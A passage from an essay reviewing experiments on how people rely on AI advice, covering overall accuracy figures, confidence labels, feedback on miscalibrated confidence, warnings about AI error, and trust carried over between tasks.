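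People still followed the program's wrong predictions. Their accuracy was about 19 percentage points lower on those pairs, and they did worse on them than people without help. Telling them the program's accuracy didn't significantly change this either, but the set had only 14 wrong predictions, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

In Lu and Yin's speed-dating experiment, by contrast, people followed an AI much more when they learned that it had been right in 80% of earlier cases than when they learned that it had been right in 50%. On a yes-or-no question, an AI that is right 50% of the time is no better than a coin flip, which is hard to ignore, whereas one that is right 70% of the time still seems worth listening to. The participants in the face experiment could also see both photos and may have thought they could judge each prediction for themselves.

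### Information about each case

Information about each case seems more promising than an overall figure, which can't single out an AI's mistakes, but it helped people only slightly in another experiment by Kokje and colleagues. They showed 75 people 160 pairs of faces with the program's prediction, and for half of the pairs added its rating of how similar the faces were, as a percentage. Participants didn't learn the program's overall accuracy. The similarity ratings improved their performance by 1.13 percentage points and made them more certain of their answers. All of the improvement came from pairs on which the program was right. When it was wrong, people did slightly worse with the ratings, though chance could explain the difference.

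Yet the similarity ratings could have helped users spot likely mistakes. The program called two faces a match if their similarity was above 60%, and most of its mistakes were close to that threshold. A careful user could have trusted it at 90% or 20% and checked again when the rating was near 60%. But only someone who knows the threshold can tell that 62% is weak support for a match. To anyone else, the number just makes the prediction look more scientific. A stated chance of being right would have been easier to use than a similarity score.

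An AI can also state how confident it is. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. People answered alone, saw an AI's answer labeled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The researchers had written the AI's answers in advance and made ten of them right. They called a label calibrated if a right answer came with high confidence or a wrong one with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was the other way round. Seeing the AI's answers raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles with calibrated labels and by 2 points on the seven with miscalibrated ones. (The other five answers came with medium confidence.)

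The study's design nearly guarantees this large difference. Someone who follows every answer labeled high-confidence and ignores every one labeled low-confidence will be helped by all the calibrated labels and misled by all the others. Many people seem to have done roughly this. An index of automation bias, which rises when people give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, was 0.46 when the AI's wrong answer was labeled high-confidence and 0.14 when it was labeled low-confidence. The index for the opposite error, keeping a wrong answer when the AI had the right one, was about 0.5 with high confidence and 6 with low.

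Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people sensed when the labels were misleading, because participants rated the AI's help as slightly more useful when the labels were calibrated (2.21 versus 2.09 on a four-point scale). A simpler explanation is that correct answers are more useful when people are willing to accept them.

The experiment shows that people act on confidence labels, whether this helps or hurts their decisions. It doesn't show that adding labels to an AI improves decisions, because nobody saw the answers without labels. All participants also got the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may account for part of the result. The "calibrated" labels were also much more accurate than ordinary calibration requires, since the answers they marked as high confidence were never wrong.

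### Learning what an AI's confidence means

Real AI systems often report more confidence than their accuracy justifies. People may be able to correct for this if they find out which answers were right. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this with 200 people in *Learning to Trust*. On each of 50 trials, participants briefly saw moving dots, then saw an AI's judgment of which color had the most dots, along with its confidence. They decided whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether it was. The numbers of dots were actually equal, so only the AI's confidence could help them judge this. The AI was right half the time in every group.

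| How the AI reported confidence | Participants right, trials 1–10 | Participants right, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (mostly above 50% when right, below when wrong) | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (lower when right) | 42% | 69% |

In a session that took a median of nine minutes, people learned to read a misleading AI about as well as a standard one, except when its confidence was reversed. With reversed confidence, 44% of participants failed to learn, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Li and Steyvers counted people as learners if they were right on more than 60% of the last twenty trials. People apparently learn much more easily that an AI exaggerates than that higher confidence means it is more likely to be wrong.

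Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. If *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is the chance a participant gives it of being right, then:

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here *b* is the person's baseline trust and *w* is how strongly she responds to the AI's confidence. After each trial, both change in proportion to how surprised she was. When the AI reports 50% confidence, the last term is zero and only *b* matters. Participants started with a *b* of about 0.6, so they gave the AI a 65% chance of being right when it reported 50%. After 50 trials with the overconfident AI, *b* had fallen to −1.9, which lowered that chance to 13%. The new estimate was much more accurate, since that AI was almost always wrong when it reported 50%.

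These people at first thought more highly of single answers than the AI's own confidence warranted, and feedback corrected this. That is probably the most encouraging evidence for anyone worried about inflated case ratings. Spitzer and Holstein's participants received no feedback, and their gap might not have lasted long if they had. But the study with feedback offered unusually good conditions for learning. The AI's confidence was so informative that an ideal observer could have been right 97% of the time, and participants learned the correct answer immediately, whereas people at work often learn it late or never.

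### Warnings

A warning is easier to provide than either feedback or good confidence scores. In three experiments reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had people diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue, based on whether dark or light cells were more common. The task was easy enough to do well without help. An AI advised them on 60 samples and made the same kind of mistake each time it was wrong. They then judged 25 more samples by themselves.

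In the first experiment, 64 people read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, 52 read that it was right 80% of the time, and 59 read neither. The two figures are equivalent, but people who read about errors followed fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions. They were also less likely to keep making the AI's typical mistake after it was removed. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be wrong or biased also reduced this carryover. The third experiment added a group that read the warning but worked without an AI. People who had both the warning and the AI still made more errors than those without the AI, so the warning only partly protected them.

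The effect of wording is a problem for the idea that performance information works by correcting people's beliefs, because someone who only lacked the figure should react the same way to "20% wrong" and "80% right". Not every experiment finds a difference between the two wordings, though. Vicente and Matute describe earlier work by Kim and Song in which people trusted an AI less, and accepted its recommendations less often, after reading either version than after reading neither.

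In the income experiment, by contrast, people who saw performance charts had a higher opinion of the program. People probably adjust their opinion toward what the information implies, so it falls if they expected near-perfection and rises if they expected little. A warning can only lower their opinion. That helps in a task they can do well alone, but it could lead them to get fewer answers right when the AI is better than they are.

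### Beliefs carried over from another task

Even when people get good information about an AI's accuracy on one task, they may apply it to other tasks. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* reports an experiment in which the same simulated assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about images. Participants did ten trials of each task, in varying order, and saw the correct answer after every trial.

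People partly carried their beliefs about the assistant from one task to the next. If one person ended a task rating its chance of being right 10 points higher than another person did, she began the next task about 3 to 4 points higher. Once the researchers accounted for these beliefs, the assistant's accuracy on the previous task made no further difference. People who trusted automation more in general also started with higher ratings, by about 8 points for each extra point on a five-point trust scale.

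The researchers treat a complete reset as the rational standard, which seems too strict. People used the same assistant each time, and a system that is good at one thing is often good at others, so some carryover is sensible. It misled people in this experiment because the researchers had set the assistant's accuracy on each task separately. Still, the result complicates the use of accuracy figures for chatbots, which people use for many tasks in one conversation. If a company truthfully advertises that its chatbot gets 95% of math problems right, people may also expect more of its legal advice. Their general rating for legal questions would then rise without any evidence about legal questions, and the gap could shrink while their beliefs became less accurate.

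### Telling users about their optimism

Spitzer and Holstein advise warning users whose case ratings exceed the AI's actual performance. This advice assumes that case ratings tend to be too high, which was hardly true of their own participants.

The recommendation is sound if designers follow it exactly, because it compares ratings with performance. But they may instead measure AI optimism as the paper does, as the difference between a person's ratings of the AI on single cases and in general. Suppose a program is right 77% of the time. Rosa rates it at 60% in general and 75% on her cases, while Karl rates it at 90% in general and 88% on his. A tool that flags this difference would warn Rosa, whose case rating is only 2 points too low, but not Karl, whose case rating is 11 points too high. If Rosa responded by lowering her case ratings to 60%, she would start doing work that the program does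 better.

A tool that compares ratings with performance would warn the right person, but it needs data on how the program does on that user's cases. Twelve cases are far too few, because a program that is right 77% of the time in the long run could easily get anywhere from seven to all twelve right. Users would also have to rate the program on case after case, which people at work are unlikely to do for long.

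For chatbots and other generative AI, Spitzer and Holstein give different advice. They want users to see sooner how the tasks they delegate turn out, to be able to rely on an AI partly instead of completely or not at all, and to see how uncertain it is about each answer. The experiments on feedback and confidence labels give some support to the first and third suggestions. Both could help whether or not AI optimism exists, since someone who learns which answers were wrong can correct an opinion that is too low as well as one that is too high.
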